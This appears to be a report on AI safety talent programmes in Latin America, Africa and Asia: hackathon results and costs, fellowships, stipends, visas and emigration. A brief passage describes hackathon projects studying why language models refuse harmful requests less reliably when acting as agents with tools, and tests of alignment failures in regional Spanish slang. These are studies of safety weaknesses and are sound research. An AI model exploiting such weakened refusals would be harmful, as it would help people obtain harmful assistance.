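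| | Chile, 2023 | Bogotá, 2026 | Mérida and Guadalajara, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took part | 50, including 10 online | 33 | 65, including 3 online |
| Reports | 13 | 11 | 19 by the organisers' count |
| Direct cost per person | $20, plus $15 for prizes | $104 | $35 |
| Direct cost per report | About $135 with prizes | $310 | About $120 |
| Earlier experience | 76% had not heard of AI safety | 2 of 13 surveyed had published on it | Nobody had published or done research on it |

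All three costs exclude the organisers' unpaid time, which was spread over more people in Mexico. AI Safety México lists 6 organisers, 12 speakers, 12 judges, 6 mentors and 6 volunteers, with some overlap. The Bogotá event relied mainly on one person, with a few helpers during the weekend. A low cost per head may therefore mean that more people worked unpaid.

### What the teams studied

Two of Bogotá's projects won $1,000 each. In *Thought Anchors for Social Bias*, Andres Mosquera studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer, to find which of the written steps establish a social bias in the final answer. A developer who wants to remove the bias needs to know where in the reasoning it takes hold.

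The other winner, *Coldron*, was an open dataset of attacks by illegal armed groups in Colombia using modified commercial drones, with an analysis of how to govern such weapons. It fitted a track on lethal autonomous weapons that the Bogotá organiser had proposed. The project drew on local knowledge that a team in London would struggle to match, but it is closer to arms control than to alignment.

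An honourable mention from Bogotá went to a more technical project on why models refuse harmful requests less reliably when they act as agents. Researchers can find a direction in a model's internal activity that is associated with refusing, and the team studied why this direction weakens when the model uses tools to complete a task instead of answering a question. Another honourable mention went to *JusticIA*, a test for bias in cases of transitional justice, the legal process a country uses to deal with crimes committed during a conflict. The test changed details of a case and compared the model's answers.

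Several Mexican teams worked on language. *Slang Bypass* was a set of tests for alignment failures in Mexican regional Spanish, and *DialectSafe* dealt with speech recognition that works less well for some dialects. For its fellowship, Apart chose a different Mexican project, on how a medium-sized country could identify its weak points in AI and protect itself through regulation. Bogotá's organiser was still waiting for Apart's decision when the site's report came out.

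Most of these projects are small tests or policy analyses. None required training a large model, and all could begin with paid access to a model, one rented chip or public records. Such topics suit a weekend hackathon, and several also use knowledge that is scarce in the main centres.

### Comparing the sites

Bogotá's organiser compiled a table of results from Apart's internal catalogue. The version below shows the share of each site's projects that the judges placed in the top 20% of all 216. It combines the five sites with fewer than five projects each.

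| Site | Projects | In the top 20% | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogotá | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| São Paulo | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| Buenos Aires | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| Ho Chi Minh City | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| Johannesburg | 9 | 2 | 22% |
| Cape Town | 14 | 3 | 21% |
| Hanoi | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Bengaluru | 14 | 2 | 14% |
| Mérida | 9 | 1 | 11% |
| New Delhi | 21 | 2 | 10% |
| Guadalajara | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| Santa Cruz, Bolivia | 5 | 0 | 0% |
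| Harare, Lusaka, Florianópolis, Da Nang, Dodoma | 12 | 3 | 25% |

Chance could produce much of this pattern. If every project had a 20% chance of reaching the top fifth, a site with 11 projects would place six or more there about 1% of the time. With 17 sites, there is about an 8% chance that at least one would have a result as surprising as Bogotá's. New Delhi's result is less surprising, since a site with 21 projects would place two or fewer about 18% of the time. The 16 sites other than Bogotá placed 24 of their 118 projects in the top fifth, or about 20%, which matches the average.

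Still, Bogotá's teams probably were better than average, and the most obvious reason is selective admission. The organiser accepted only a third of applicants and chose them partly for their research ideas. The hackathon in Mexico was open to people with no experience and aimed to introduce them to the field, so the quality of the reports is not quite a fair way to compare the two events. Eight of the 33 people who came to Bogotá submitted nothing, so some of its weaker ideas may never have reached the judges.

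Longer preparation did not make up for the difference in experience. Mexico's organisers gave talks for months beforehand, while Bogotá's organiser had six weeks to prepare. The talks may well have helped, and Mexico's organisers thought they clearly improved the participants' proposals. Cape Town's organisers had also run a site before. AI Safety South Africa's *AISSA x Apart* records 13 people at an Apart hackathon in November 2025. In June, about as many of the Cape Town teams' projects placed in the top fifth as would be expected by chance.

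Bogotá's organiser believed it was the only site with expert mentors available all weekend. But AI Safety México also reports active mentoring throughout its event, so the presence of mentors alone cannot explain the gap between the two countries. The mentors' experience might explain it. Bogotá's mentors included a Google employee online and a former United Nations arms investigator in person, although none of the technical mentors were on site.

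Teams also had different amounts of time together. Secure AI Futures Lab's *Global South AI Safety Hackathon* lists the New Delhi site for 20 June only, while teams in Bogotá could work and sleep in the same house for three nights. The judges came from the regions, and some may have scored more generously than others.

The prizes are an even weaker guide to a site's quality. Apart divided the six prizes by region, with three for Latin America, two for Asia-Pacific and one for Africa. Colombian teams won all three Latin American prizes, but one of them worked remotely from Cali. Bogotá is the only site with winners in the table, so the other four winning teams came from places without a site.

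Judging by the rankings, meeting in person had no clear effect on research quality. Teams in cities with a physical site wrote about 60% of the reports and took about 70% of the places in the top 20%, but only about 45% of the places in the top 10%. The main benefit of meeting in person may be social. Participants in Bogotá said they had come in person mostly to meet people, find teammates and concentrate better.

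The number of projects is also somewhat uncertain, since the table lists 14 for Mérida and Guadalajara combined, while AI Safety México counts 19. Teams reported their own locations for the table, so some may have named a different town. The three online participants could account for at most three of the five missing projects, and only if each worked alone. Both sources list one Mexican project in the top 20%, which is 7% or 5% of the Mexican projects, depending on the count.

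AI Safety México adds that four of its 19 projects ranked in the top half, which it considers notable for a group with almost no experience. If the projects had been of average quality, nine or ten would have ranked there, and four or fewer would have done so only about 1% of the time. The Mexican reports were weaker than average by the judges' standards, which is unsurprising for beginners. This does not mean the weekend failed, since the organisers' aim was to bring new people into the field.

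### What the surveys can show

Sixteen of the people at the Bogotá site answered Apart's survey after the event. On average, they rated their likelihood of recommending the hackathon at 9.3 out of 10, and 15 were significantly more interested in AI safety than before. Fourteen said they were now trying to move into the field, and another already worked in it. Nine were continuing their project or starting related work, and five more planned to when they could.

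Like the ratings of courses, these answers are poor evidence of career changes. Only about half of the attendees answered, and the organiser advised readers to treat the figure of 14 with caution. If none of the other 17 attendees was trying to enter the field, the true share was 42%. "Trying" could also mean anything from applying for fellowships to reading job advertisements. And because the site had favoured applicants with an existing interest in AI safety, some were probably trying to enter the field before they arrived.

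How a survey asks about motivation greatly affects the results. Participants in Apart's early hackathons reported an average shift of 9.15 percentage points towards working on AI safety. Even with a shift that small, almost everyone could say they were "more interested". Apart also asks participants how valuable the weekend was compared with what they would otherwise have done. In the early events, 80% said it was at least twice as valuable, and in Bogotá 10 of 16 said at least five times, though people are bad at estimating this right after a hackathon.

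A better survey would ask what people had done since the hackathon and include some who didn't attend. Bogotá has two possible comparison groups: the 120 or so applicants who were turned down, and the 27 or so who won a place but never came. The rejected applicants were presumably weaker on average. Those who never came had passed the same selection as the attendees but may have been less keen, unless something outside their control kept them away. One strong applicant, for example, had to work at a polling station because the last day fell on a national election.

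No site appears to have published a follow-up. The June event's organisers can't be faulted for this, because six months will not have passed until 21 December 2026. Apart has less excuse for the lack of follow-ups to its earlier events, some of which took place more than three years ago.

### How many hackathon projects continue

Studies of ordinary software hackathons give a rough idea of what to expect. The bleakest figures come from 11,889 student projects at American hackathons in 2018 and 2019. According to It Will Never Work in Theory's *Do Hackathon Projects Change the World?* (2021), 77% of code changes happened within the first week, and only 7% of projects had any activity six months after the event. At that rate, about 15 of the 216 projects from June would still be active in December, and Bogotá would be unlikely to have any of them.

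*The 2nd Workshop on Hacking and Making at Time-Bounded Events* (Pe-Than and Nolte, 2018) includes a case study of five teams at Microsoft's 2017 hackathon. Shortly after the event, 70% of the participants wanted to continue their project. Some months later, two of the five projects were set to continue, but without any of their original members. To continue, a project needed resources, a fit with an existing product and people who cared about it. In Bogotá, 9 of 16 respondents said they were continuing or starting related work, but they have fewer resources than Microsoft employees.

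Other research is more encouraging. *What Happens to All These Hackathon Projects?*, by Nolte, Chounta and Herbsleb, studied whether projects in many fields continued, and ICTworks' *How to Have Long-Term Hackathon Engagement and Success* (2024) summarises the finding as a considerable number carrying on. *Computational Diplomacy* (2024) examined hackathons on social and environmental goals and found that average activity on the projects' code declined slowly over at least 700 days. If the decline follows a power law with the fitted exponent of 0.876, activity would be about 13% of its day-10 level by day 100 and about 2% by day 700.

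The average can decline slowly even when only 7% of projects survive, because a few projects that become busy can keep it up for years. The two samples also differ, and a student who builds an app for a weekend competition may have less reason to continue than a volunteer who works on a public problem.

Hackathon code can also be reused in other projects. *One-off Events?* (Mahmoud, Dey and colleagues, 2022) traced the code from 22,183 hackathon projects and searched for exact copies elsewhere. About a third of the code that teams wrote during the events turned up in other projects, mostly small ones. The creators had generally done little to encourage this and often didn't know about it. They were satisfied with their projects but had little intention of continuing them. Code from larger teams and code with an open-source licence was more likely to spread. A safety team could encourage reuse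 at no cost by publishing its test questions and code under an open licence.

None of these studies covers AI safety research, and code activity is an imperfect measure of it. A policy report has no code, and a team may finish a small experiment over the weekend and have nothing to add. Hackathons can also help people whose projects end. In the Microsoft study, participants learned technical skills, met colleagues and in some cases won promotions. For the talent pipeline, whether participants are still doing research a year later matters more than whether anyone has updated the project's files. Still, the general studies suggest that organisers should expect most teams to stop unless somebody actively helps them.

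### What went wrong, and what organisers could change

Some of the failures the organisers describe are easy to fix. The Bogotá site opened with a talk that an inexperienced volunteer had generated with AI and nobody had checked. The talk and the recorded technical introduction that followed were poorly received, and the organiser thought this might have reduced attendance for the rest of the weekend. The site also didn't publish a list of participants and their ideas beforehand, which made forming teams confusing. One of the strongest participants left partly because he couldn't tell whom to work with.

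Bogotá's teams, who also had unreliable internet, received no computing credits, although Apart Research wrote in November 2025 that its partners gave each hackathon team $400 of free computing power. The site's 11 teams would have received $4,400 in total, more than the whole event cost. The partners may have changed their terms, or Apart and the site may have misunderstood each other. In either case, a written list of what each site will receive would let organisers budget for the rest.

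In Mexico, many participants arrived expecting to build a product that worked well enough to show, rather than to find out whether a claim was true and where it failed. AI Safety México discovered this during a three-hour practice round on the first day, early enough for mentors to redirect the teams. In Chile, most teams chose questions that were too hard for them. Participants in both countries needed help choosing a small question they could answer. Starting this help before the weekend would leave more time for the research.

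Weak follow-up is probably the most serious failure, because any lasting benefit depends on what participants do next. Chile's organisers did not hold a proper closing session, and some teams felt lost when they went home to finish their proposals. Bogotá's organiser arranged a picnic and individual conversations, posted opportunities every day in a WhatsApp group, and encouraged people to take BlueDot courses. One of the speakers was discussing a local research group with AI Safety Colombia. This was more than most volunteers could manage, but it depended on one person working in the evenings around another job.

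Organisers don't need to support everyone. *How to organize an in-person, online or hybrid hackathon* (2020), a planning guide, says that most participants may not want to continue, or may lose interest quickly. It advises organisers to identify those who do want to continue and concentrate on helping them. Of the 25 people who submitted a report in Bogotá, perhaps five to ten would need a mentor and a deadline for the next two months, which a part-time coordinator could manage.

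Apart's follow-up programme is too small to do this for every site. In the year to November 2025, Apart supported 45 people in the Studio and said it was operating at capacity with about four full-time staff. If the June reports had two to three authors each, a year's places would cover fewer than one in ten of those authors.

A funder with $3,430 could pay for another site like Bogotá's or for three people in the Studio. In a city with no AI safety group, the site is probably the better choice, because nobody yet knows who is interested. In Bogotá, where the organiser has a list of 179 applicants and 25 people who have finished a report, helping the best teams continue would probably achieve more.

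## Paid fellowships and the step into a job

In November 2024 Condor Camp, the Brazilian programme, ran a seven-day residential camp in South Africa for 24 students. The organisers asked participants before and after the camp what might keep them from working in AI safety. According to the organisers' account in Manifund's *AI Safety Camp South Africa Condor Camp*, the number who named a lack of knowledge fell from 15 to 8, while the number who named funding rose from 5 to 10. Fewer participants were concerned about contacts (down from 11 to 9) or uncertain about career paths (down from 11 to 8).

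The students had probably learned enough to notice the next obstacle, which was how to pay rent during three months of research. Someone who has only just heard of interpretability is not yet thinking about that. But the camp also included career coaching, which may simply have drawn their attention to money.

The sample is too small to prove much. If the same people answered both surveys and nobody stopped naming funding, then five people added it. Five changes all in the same direction would happen by chance about 6% of the time. If some people dropped funding while others added it, the evidence is weaker. The number of respondents is also unclear. The organisers calculated the shares out of 25, although 24 people took part, and the camp's ratings seem to come from only 18. If only 18 people answered the second survey on barriers too, the share naming funding rose from 20% to 56%, and part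 of the fall in concern about knowledge came from missing answers.

The students' later applications also suggest that places were scarce. Eight applied to entry-level programmes, such as fellowships at Impact Academy and Anthropic. All eight passed the first screening and two got further, but the organisers do not report that anyone won a place. Six students were building up local AI safety activity, and participants founded the first AI safety groups at the universities of Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch.

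Condor Camp had a similar record in Brazil, where 25% of alumni of its three camps were working on community building and 4% held what the organisers called AI safety positions, which included part-time places on SPAR. Alumni who cannot find research posts can still organise courses for others, but the people they teach will face the same shortage of posts.

The South African camp cost $61,004 by the organisers' total, though the items they list add up to about $66,400. The cost per participant was therefore $2,500 to $2,800. The original budget set aside $8,000 for participants' projects after the camp, but the final list of spending doesn't include them. A public appeal for $25,000 raised $656, and the organisers paid for most of the camp from money they already had. The money spent on the camp would have supported about three people on a three-month research fellowship in Cape Town.

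### Why the stipend matters

Unlike a course, a fellowship needs stipends and supervisors at the same time, and its graduates need jobs soon afterwards. If the organiser can't pay stipends, only people with savings can take part, and fellows who have no supervisor are likely to choose bad problems and get stuck.

Stipends quickly become the largest cost. AI Safety Camp, a long-running programme of part-time team research projects, estimated in late 2024 that $70,000 would pay three organisers to run 35 projects. Running 40 projects with stipends would cost $300,000, raising the cost per project from $2,000 to $7,500, even though the programme offers stipends only to participants who say the money would help their work. The organisers value stipends because they free young researchers from side jobs and encourage them to finish.

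Earlier that year, AI Safety Camp's stipend fund was almost empty. The organisers wrote in *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10* that if they could pay only some participants, they would prioritise those from low- and middle-income countries, because a small amount of money buys more there. This is a sensible use of a small fund, but an extra $500 doesn't let someone leave a job that supports a family.

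Even in the main centres, many fellows depend on the money. In one survey of MATS alumni, only 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. Fewer than half of the alumni answered. All of them had accepted a paid place, so the survey left out people who never applied because they could not afford a career gap.

A grant to an individual, such as BlueDot's for career transitions, can replace a stipend, but the recipient still has to find a supervisor.

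### Cape Town: ten places, more than a thousand applicants

AI Safety South Africa ran two introductory courses, each with more than 100 participants, before creating one of the few full-time research fellowships in Africa. Its founder, Leo Hyams, claimed to have helped at least ten people make major career changes. They included a software engineer at BlueDot, a MATS fellow and people who had published papers at leading conferences. Most people on the courses had no comparable next step in South Africa.

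The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship ran from January to April 2026. According to the organisers' appeal on Manifund, more than 1,000 people had applied before the deadline, but the organisers had money for only six fellows at that point. They wanted 12 to 15, because a larger group would give each fellow more colleagues to learn from and leave a wider network connected to Cape Town. The University of Cape Town's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025) advertised 12 places, but in the end there were ten.

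Each fellowship place cost about $20,500. Fellows were paid a stipend of $3,000 a month, and the programme also covered their accommodation (10% of the budget, or $2,050 per fellow) and flights (5%). The fiscal sponsor's fee was 8%, or about $1,640 per fellow, which is four times the compute budget. Ten places come to $205,000, so the organisers had to combine several funders. The Cooperative AI Foundation pledged $100,000 on condition that they raised another $35,000 elsewhere, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gave $30,000.

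If just 3% of the applicants were good enough, the organisers turned away twice as many suitable people as they admitted. Another 20 places at $20,500 each would have cost $410,000, a modest sum for a large funder, but the extra fellows would also have needed mentors.

The fellowship recruited worldwide, so its acceptance rate of about 1% does not measure an African student's chances. Applicants included people from Oxford, Stanford and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists fellows from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland. Since there were ten fellows and each of these eight countries had at least one, between two and four came from Africa.

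African researchers can also benefit in other ways from an international cohort in their city. In March, Policy Innovation Lab and AI Safety South Africa hosted a workshop at Stellenbosch University where several fellows presented their work, and more than 80 guests came to the closing event in Cape Town. Oscar Duys and Joseph Low presented Habermolt, a tool for exploring whether AI agents can find out people's views and represent them faithfully in a group discussion. Omer Abead presented a framework for testing whether agents share private information appropriately with other agents. These events gave local students a chance to meet researchers working on current problems, but nobody has measured whether such meetings lead to supervision or jobs.

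The fellowship also employed local research managers, including Claude Formanek, a doctoral student at the University of Cape Town who had already published at leading machine-learning conferences. If these managers stay in Cape Town after the visitors leave, their experience would make a second fellowship there easier to run.

### Fellowships in Buenos Aires and Nairobi, and placements abroad

The AISAR programme in Buenos Aires uses local supervisors. It began with a $77,000 grant for a six-month scheme at the University of Buenos Aires' Institute of Computer Science. Iván Arcuschin and Agustín Martinez Suñé designed it to pair master's students and recent graduates with established researchers at the university, according to Good Ventures' *AI Safety Argentina* (2025). BAISH reports that the programme had six scholars in the second half of 2025 and has expanded to 15 places for its second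 round.

Scholars work in person for 20 hours a week and receive $600 a month and a compute budget, according to BAISH's *Our Programs*. Stipends for the first six scholars came to $21,600, or 28% of the grant, and would come to $54,000 for 15. Nobody needs a visa or an international flight, and a student can stay enrolled or keep a part-time job.

AISAR's stipend of $600 a month is low even by local standards. At the rate BAISH budgets for its organisers, the same hours would cost $1,500. A student who lives with parents may manage on $600, but a software engineer with children probably cannot, so AISAR suits people near the start of their careers. Its supervisors are established in computer science, though safety organisations abroad may not know them.

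Kenya's ILINA Program has tried to pay more. Its Junior Research Fellowship is for people early in their careers and has governance and technical tracks, according to the 2026 listing *Junior Research Fellowship*. In an appeal on Manifund, ILINA sought funding to pay each fellow $12,000, in line with other fellowships on catastrophic AI risks, and to cover conference travel. It was still $79,950 short, an amount that would cover six stipends and leave about $8,000 for travel.

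ILINA said it had helped talented Africans join leading fellowships and AI governance organisations, but it gave no numbers. One donor said they were betting on the founder, Cecil Abungu, whose work they knew. Abungu also had to ask how to get the money to ILINA's fiscal sponsor in Berkeley.

Impact Academy, which looks for technical talent worldwide, placed people at existing organisations instead of creating research posts in the applicants' countries. Its *Launching applications for the Global AI Safety Fellowship*, published in late 2024, offered three to six months of paid, full-time work. Partners included the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI, Conjecture and the UK's AI safety institute. Fellows who did well might be able to stay on.

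This design gives each fellow both a supervisor and a possible employer, which few local programmes can do. Each place also depends on a partner's capacity and usually on a visa. Selection took four to six weeks after the initial application, according to a copy of the call posted by YouthHubAfrica, and pay depended on the fellow's location. Impact Academy does not appear to have published how many fellows it placed or how many stayed.

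| Programme | Length | Places | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, Cape Town | 3 months, full-time | 10 | $3,000 a month, plus accommodation |
| AISAR, Buenos Aires | 6 months, 20 hours a week | 6, then 15 | $600 a month |
| ILINA Junior Research Fellowship, Kenya | Not stated in its appeal | Not stated in its appeal | $12,000 in total, if it raised the money |
| Impact Academy, at partner organisations | 3 to 6 months, full-time | Not published | Depends on location |
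| Pivotal, London | 9 weeks, full-time | Varies by round | £6,000 to £8,000 in total, plus £2,000 for accommodation, and travel support |

Pivotal, which the table includes for comparison, has its largest advantage after the nine weeks end. About 70% of recent fellows continued on fully funded extensions of up to six months, according to Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*. An extension gives a fellow time to finish a paper and apply for jobs while still earning. A fellow who leaves Cape Town after three months with an unfinished paper may have to look for any available job. If money is short, paying half of a cohort for another three months could be more useful than admitting more people, but no fellowship seems to have tested this.

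### What happens to fellows afterwards

The largest dataset on former fellows covers 647 people from nine programmes, including MATS and Apart's fellowship. A preliminary analysis, *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, found that about 80% were still working in AI safety. The analyst used AI tools to collect the data, had no formal definition of AI safety work, and described the results as a rough guide. About 11% had gone on to another fellowship, which may be a reasonable way to extend their training but also means another temporary income and perhaps another visa.

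Most of the programmes are based in rich countries, and the published figures are not broken down by country, so readers cannot tell from them whether a Nigerian fellow is as likely as a British one to find a job. They also cannot tell how many people would have entered the field without a fellowship. An evaluation specialist who audited 17 talent programmes in 2026 found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group.

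Programmes could make a fair comparison without much difficulty, because they already score applicants and have their contact details. Eighteen months later, they could compare the people who scored just above the cut-off with those just below it. Most cohorts are too small for a reliable answer, so several programmes would need to combine their data. The result would apply mainly to borderline candidates and might miss a large effect on one exceptional fellow. Some organisers think such fellows account for most of a programme's value.

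BAISH has one of the more detailed records among regional groups. It says it was instrumental in placing at least five members, including directors, in full-time AI safety roles. It also helped 20 members get into outside fellowships and training programmes. It lists about 25 places, so some members probably attended more than one programme. Eight of the places were on ML4Good, a short training camp, and four were on part-time SPAR projects, so only some of the 20 members had reached full-time supervised research.

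More than 80 people have taken BAISH's courses. If all five placements came from that group, about 6% of participants have found full-time roles. The true rate is probably lower, because directors may have entered the field by another route. Some recent participants may still find a role.

In *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, Khire, yix and colleagues report that at least 15 members of the Atlanta student group moved into AI safety roles in one academic year, three times as many as BAISH placed in about two years. They call the year an outlier, and "roles" may include temporary positions that BAISH would count separately. The Georgia Tech group's members can also apply for American jobs more easily, and the difference is weak evidence of how well either group teaches.

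A placement also adds less to the field if an equally good person would otherwise have taken the job. This matters most for junior posts that attract many qualified applicants. A new post in Buenos Aires is more likely to increase the total amount of work, because the field gains a job as well as a person to fill it.

### Local posts, remote posts and emigration

A graduate who finds paid work may join a local organisation, work from home for a foreign one, or move abroad. Programmes usually count these outcomes together, although each affects the graduate's home country very differently.

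Local jobs require someone to fund a local organisation. AI Safety South Africa has received $117,000 from Coefficient Giving for general support and $134,000 from the UK's AI safety institute to study how to make tests of AI models more scientific. Hyams had earlier led a team of four that completed four paid tasks for the same institute. Such contracts let people in Cape Town do technical work for a major foreign employer without leaving, but the organisation has to win a new contract when each one ends.

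Remote posts are easier to create because the employer already exists. An employee who stays in Buenos Aires can keep a lower cost of living and may still help teach a course in the evening. The employer avoids paying for a visa, but it has to comply with foreign tax and employment law or hire the person as a contractor. Contractors often have to arrange their own sick pay and pension.

Time zones also affect how quickly newcomers can get help. Cape Town is one or two hours ahead of London, and Buenos Aires is three or four behind, so people in either city can share most of a working day with colleagues in London. Manila is 15 or 16 hours ahead of San Francisco. A senior engineer can work around that, but a newcomer who needs frequent help may wait until the next day for an answer.

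BAISH's five placements include jobs at EquiStamp, 80,000 Hours and Apart Research, which are all foreign organisations. BAISH does not say how many of the five people still live in Argentina. If most of them work remotely, Buenos Aires has gained experienced people who could supervise AISAR scholars, but if most have moved, BAISH has mainly helped people leave for jobs abroad. Condor Camp's 4% also doesn't show how many people stayed in their home country, since its examples include a research assistant at GovAI, a governance research organisation in Britain.

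### Visas and relocation

People who want to work in the main centres also need permission to live there. Impact Academy made its placements subject to visas and promised fellows shared office space in other cities if their visas were delayed. That lets fellows start on time, but working alone in a shared office is a poor substitute for working beside the team that might hire them.

The H-1B is the main American visa for skilled employees, so it matters more for the job after a fellowship than for the fellowship itself. Employers normally pay $2,000 to $5,000 in fees, according to The Korea Times' *Trump extends push for $100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026). In September 2025, President Trump added a $100,000 fee to new applications for workers outside the United States. People already in the country on student visas were exempt.

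The fee was not in force in late November 2026. A federal court in Massachusetts ruled in June that it was an unlawful tax. The American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy* reports that Trump extended the fee for a year in September, but another judge soon blocked it on procedural grounds, and the government suspended it while the cases continued. In August the government had proposed a separate fee of $103,265 through the normal rule-making process. That proposal is also likely to face legal challenges.

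The proposed fee would apply to applications for the roughly 85,000 H-1B visas available each year under a legal cap, including applications for foreign students already in the country. Universities and some non-profit research organisations are exempt from the cap, so some safety organisations might avoid the fee. For the others, even a one-in-five chance of paying it would add about $20,000 to the expected cost of a hire. The full fee would fund a BAISH organiser for almost three years or five fellows in Cape Town.

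Junior applicants are also at a disadvantage because the US government has replaced the random lottery for capped H-1B visas with one that favours higher wages, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle* (2026). A well-paid engineer at a large AI company therefore has a better chance than a new researcher at a small charity. The article reports that registrations have fallen by nearly 40% since the change, though the threat of the $100,000 fee probably contributed to the fall as well.

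British visa rules filter people mainly by salary. In July 2025 the government raised the usual minimum for a Skilled Worker visa to £41,700 a year, with lower minimums for some people early in their careers. Most applicants also pay a health surcharge in advance, set at £1,035 per year of the visa since 2024. A three-year visa therefore costs £3,105 plus the visa fee, and the surcharge alone is more than an AISAR scholar receives in six months. A large employer may pay these costs, but a small one may not have a licence to sponsor foreign workers.

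A fellowship can avoid some of these obstacles by meeting elsewhere. The organisers of the Cape Town fellowship presented the city as cheaper than Britain or the United States and as an option for researchers who face restrictive visa rules. The fellowship paid $3,000 a month, 60% of what MATS pays, but also provided free accommodation. PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, has also chosen Cape Town for its winter round, from November 2026 to February 2027. It planned to pay about 20 researchers the same monthly stipend and accepted applications from every country.

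Cape Town is easier for many people to get to than San Francisco, but it is not convenient for all of them. PIBBSS offers letters to support short-term visa applications, so some of its fellows evidently need permission to enter South Africa too, and flights from Latin America or South-East Asia can be long and expensive. PIBBSS also recruits mainly people with doctorates or similar research experience, so its 20 places do little to help the typical graduate of a local introductory course.

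Manila could serve South-East Asia in a similar way. Citizens of most countries in the region can visit the Philippines briefly without a visa, and WhiteBox and TARA have already taught technical courses there. A three-month fellowship would outlast the usual visa-free stay, so the organisers would have to arrange extensions. They would also need to bring in or recruit more experienced supervisors than WhiteBox could find in 2024.

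Holding a fellowship in a city that is easier to reach does not change where the jobs are. A fellow from Lusaka may reach Cape Town easily, write a good paper with a mentor at MIT and then find that nearly all suitable employers are in countries that are hard to enter. The fellowship still helps, because the mentor can recommend the fellow for a remote job, but it only postpones the visa problem for anyone whose next employer wants them in the office.

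### The dispute over emigration

Critics of emigration worry that programmes in poorer countries train people for organisations in rich ones. When a member leaves a small group, it may lose its only technical teacher or the only person whose recommendation a foreign employer would trust. Emigration is also why the best technical mentors for Bogotá's hackathon were available only online.

Such losses are common across AI research. MacroPolo, an American think tank, traced the careers of researchers who published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In 2019, almost all the top researchers with first degrees from Indian universities were working abroad. By 2022, about one in five had stayed in India. The figures cover a select group and do not single out safety researchers, but they suggest that many of the strongest candidates leave and that the share can change within a few years.

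Tighter visa rules can keep people at home, though not always in the jobs they wanted. The Korea Times reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, is among the large users of H-1B visas that have moved to expand in India. A company that size can open another office when it cannot bring workers to California, but a safety charity with ten staff is more likely to hire one remote contractor or choose a candidate who needs no visa.

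The main argument for emigration is that people should do research where they can do it best. If a Kenyan researcher makes faster progress on alignment beside experienced colleagues in London, people in Kenya also benefit, because methods for making models more reliable can spread through published papers. This argument is weaker for work on a particular government or language. A former official who leaves Nairobi cannot easily keep up with what Kenyan ministries are doing, and a foreign employer may have little reason to pay for that work.

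Emigrants also send money home. A researcher in London who sends $500 a month provides almost as much as an AISAR stipend, and this may matter more to a family than the growth of a local research group. But remittances usually go to households, so they do not pay for an organiser or replace a supervisor unless the researcher also donates to the group.

People who emigrate can still mentor students at home for a couple of hours a week and give them references that foreign employers trust. Some may return with savings and contacts and start an organisation. These benefits are plausible, but no AI safety programme appears to have published how many emigrants mentor people at home or move back.

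A departure does more harm while a group has only one experienced member, because the group may then have to stop supervising projects. Once it has several, it can lose one and gain a contact abroad. Funders could reduce the harm by paying a departing researcher to supervise a successor for a few months. Such departures are a practical concern for BAISH, because its directors are among the five people it counts as placed and it still relies on volunteers to run the group.

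## Universities, regional networks and government safety institutes

BAISH has no permanent posts, so when a director leaves, their work may stop. At a university, the salary usually stays in the budget and the department can advertise for a successor. Universities also award degrees that employers outside AI safety recognise, and they already have the legal status and bank accounts that funders look for.

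Governments consult universities more readily than they consult volunteers. The British foreign ministry (FCDO) reviewed AI4D, an aid programme it runs with Canada, in *AI for Development* (2025). In a single year, researchers with AI4D grants helped draft the national AI strategies of Senegal, Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya, Uganda and South Africa, and the African Union's continental strategy. Safe AI Philippines, which relies on volunteers, counted getting one phrase into a parliamentary resolution as an achievement.

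A new centre may not last as long as the university that hosts it, though. The main African centre for AI safety began with a three-year plan and foreign funding.

### The African Hub in Cape Town

The University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation with a team of 13, launched the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security on 28 September 2025. Jonathan Shock, interim director of the university's AI initiative, leads it with Rachel Adams, the Center's chief executive. Britain and Canada pay for it through AI4D.

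According to the UCT AI Initiative's *About the Hub*, the organisers planned two courses at honours level, which in South Africa usually means a year of study after a first degree. One is an interdisciplinary course on AI safety, peace and security in Africa, and the other is a technical course in the mathematics department. The hub has places for 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student. It also planned red-teaming workshops, quarterly hackathons and a course on AI diplomacy for African officials.

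Few of these students will be able to supervise others soon. A doctorate usually takes at least three years, so the one doctoral student would finish about when the hub's first plan ends. The honours courses could help sooner by preparing students for a fellowship. The organisers of Cape Town's cooperative AI fellowship wanted their research and network to inform the hub's work, according to Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*. A student could then take a degree and work with a foreign mentor without leaving Cape Town.

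The UCT AI Initiative's *Impact & Outcomes* lists at least six publications, training for more than 20 researchers from at least seven countries, and influence on policy in at least two. The page is undated, and these figures look like targets rather than results.

Most of the work under way by early 2026 concerned governance. The main current project in the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) is a study of how AI harms women and girls, in which researchers meet community organisations to classify the harms and record them in a register. In August 2026 the university's AI initiative closed applications for a master's fellowship in AI governance and harm mapping. The technical honours course would do more for alignment, because it could teach mathematics graduates to run experiments.

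The university will also host a computing cluster for African researchers. In *Africa Compute Initiative*, the International Development Research Centre (IDRC), the Canadian half of AI4D, puts the project's funding at 8.4 million Canadian dollars (about US$6 million) over three years. The project held its first workshop only in June 2026. Small experiments are already cheap to run on rented chips, so the cluster would mainly help researchers who train larger models.

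### Dependence on foreign aid

AI4D has a budget of £63.6 million for the five years to March 2029, £53 million of it from Britain. It pays for 12 or 13 university laboratories in Africa (official statements differ), along with policy centres and projects on health, farming and education. The Cape Town hub is the first of these laboratories to specialise in policy and governance, according to IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI*.

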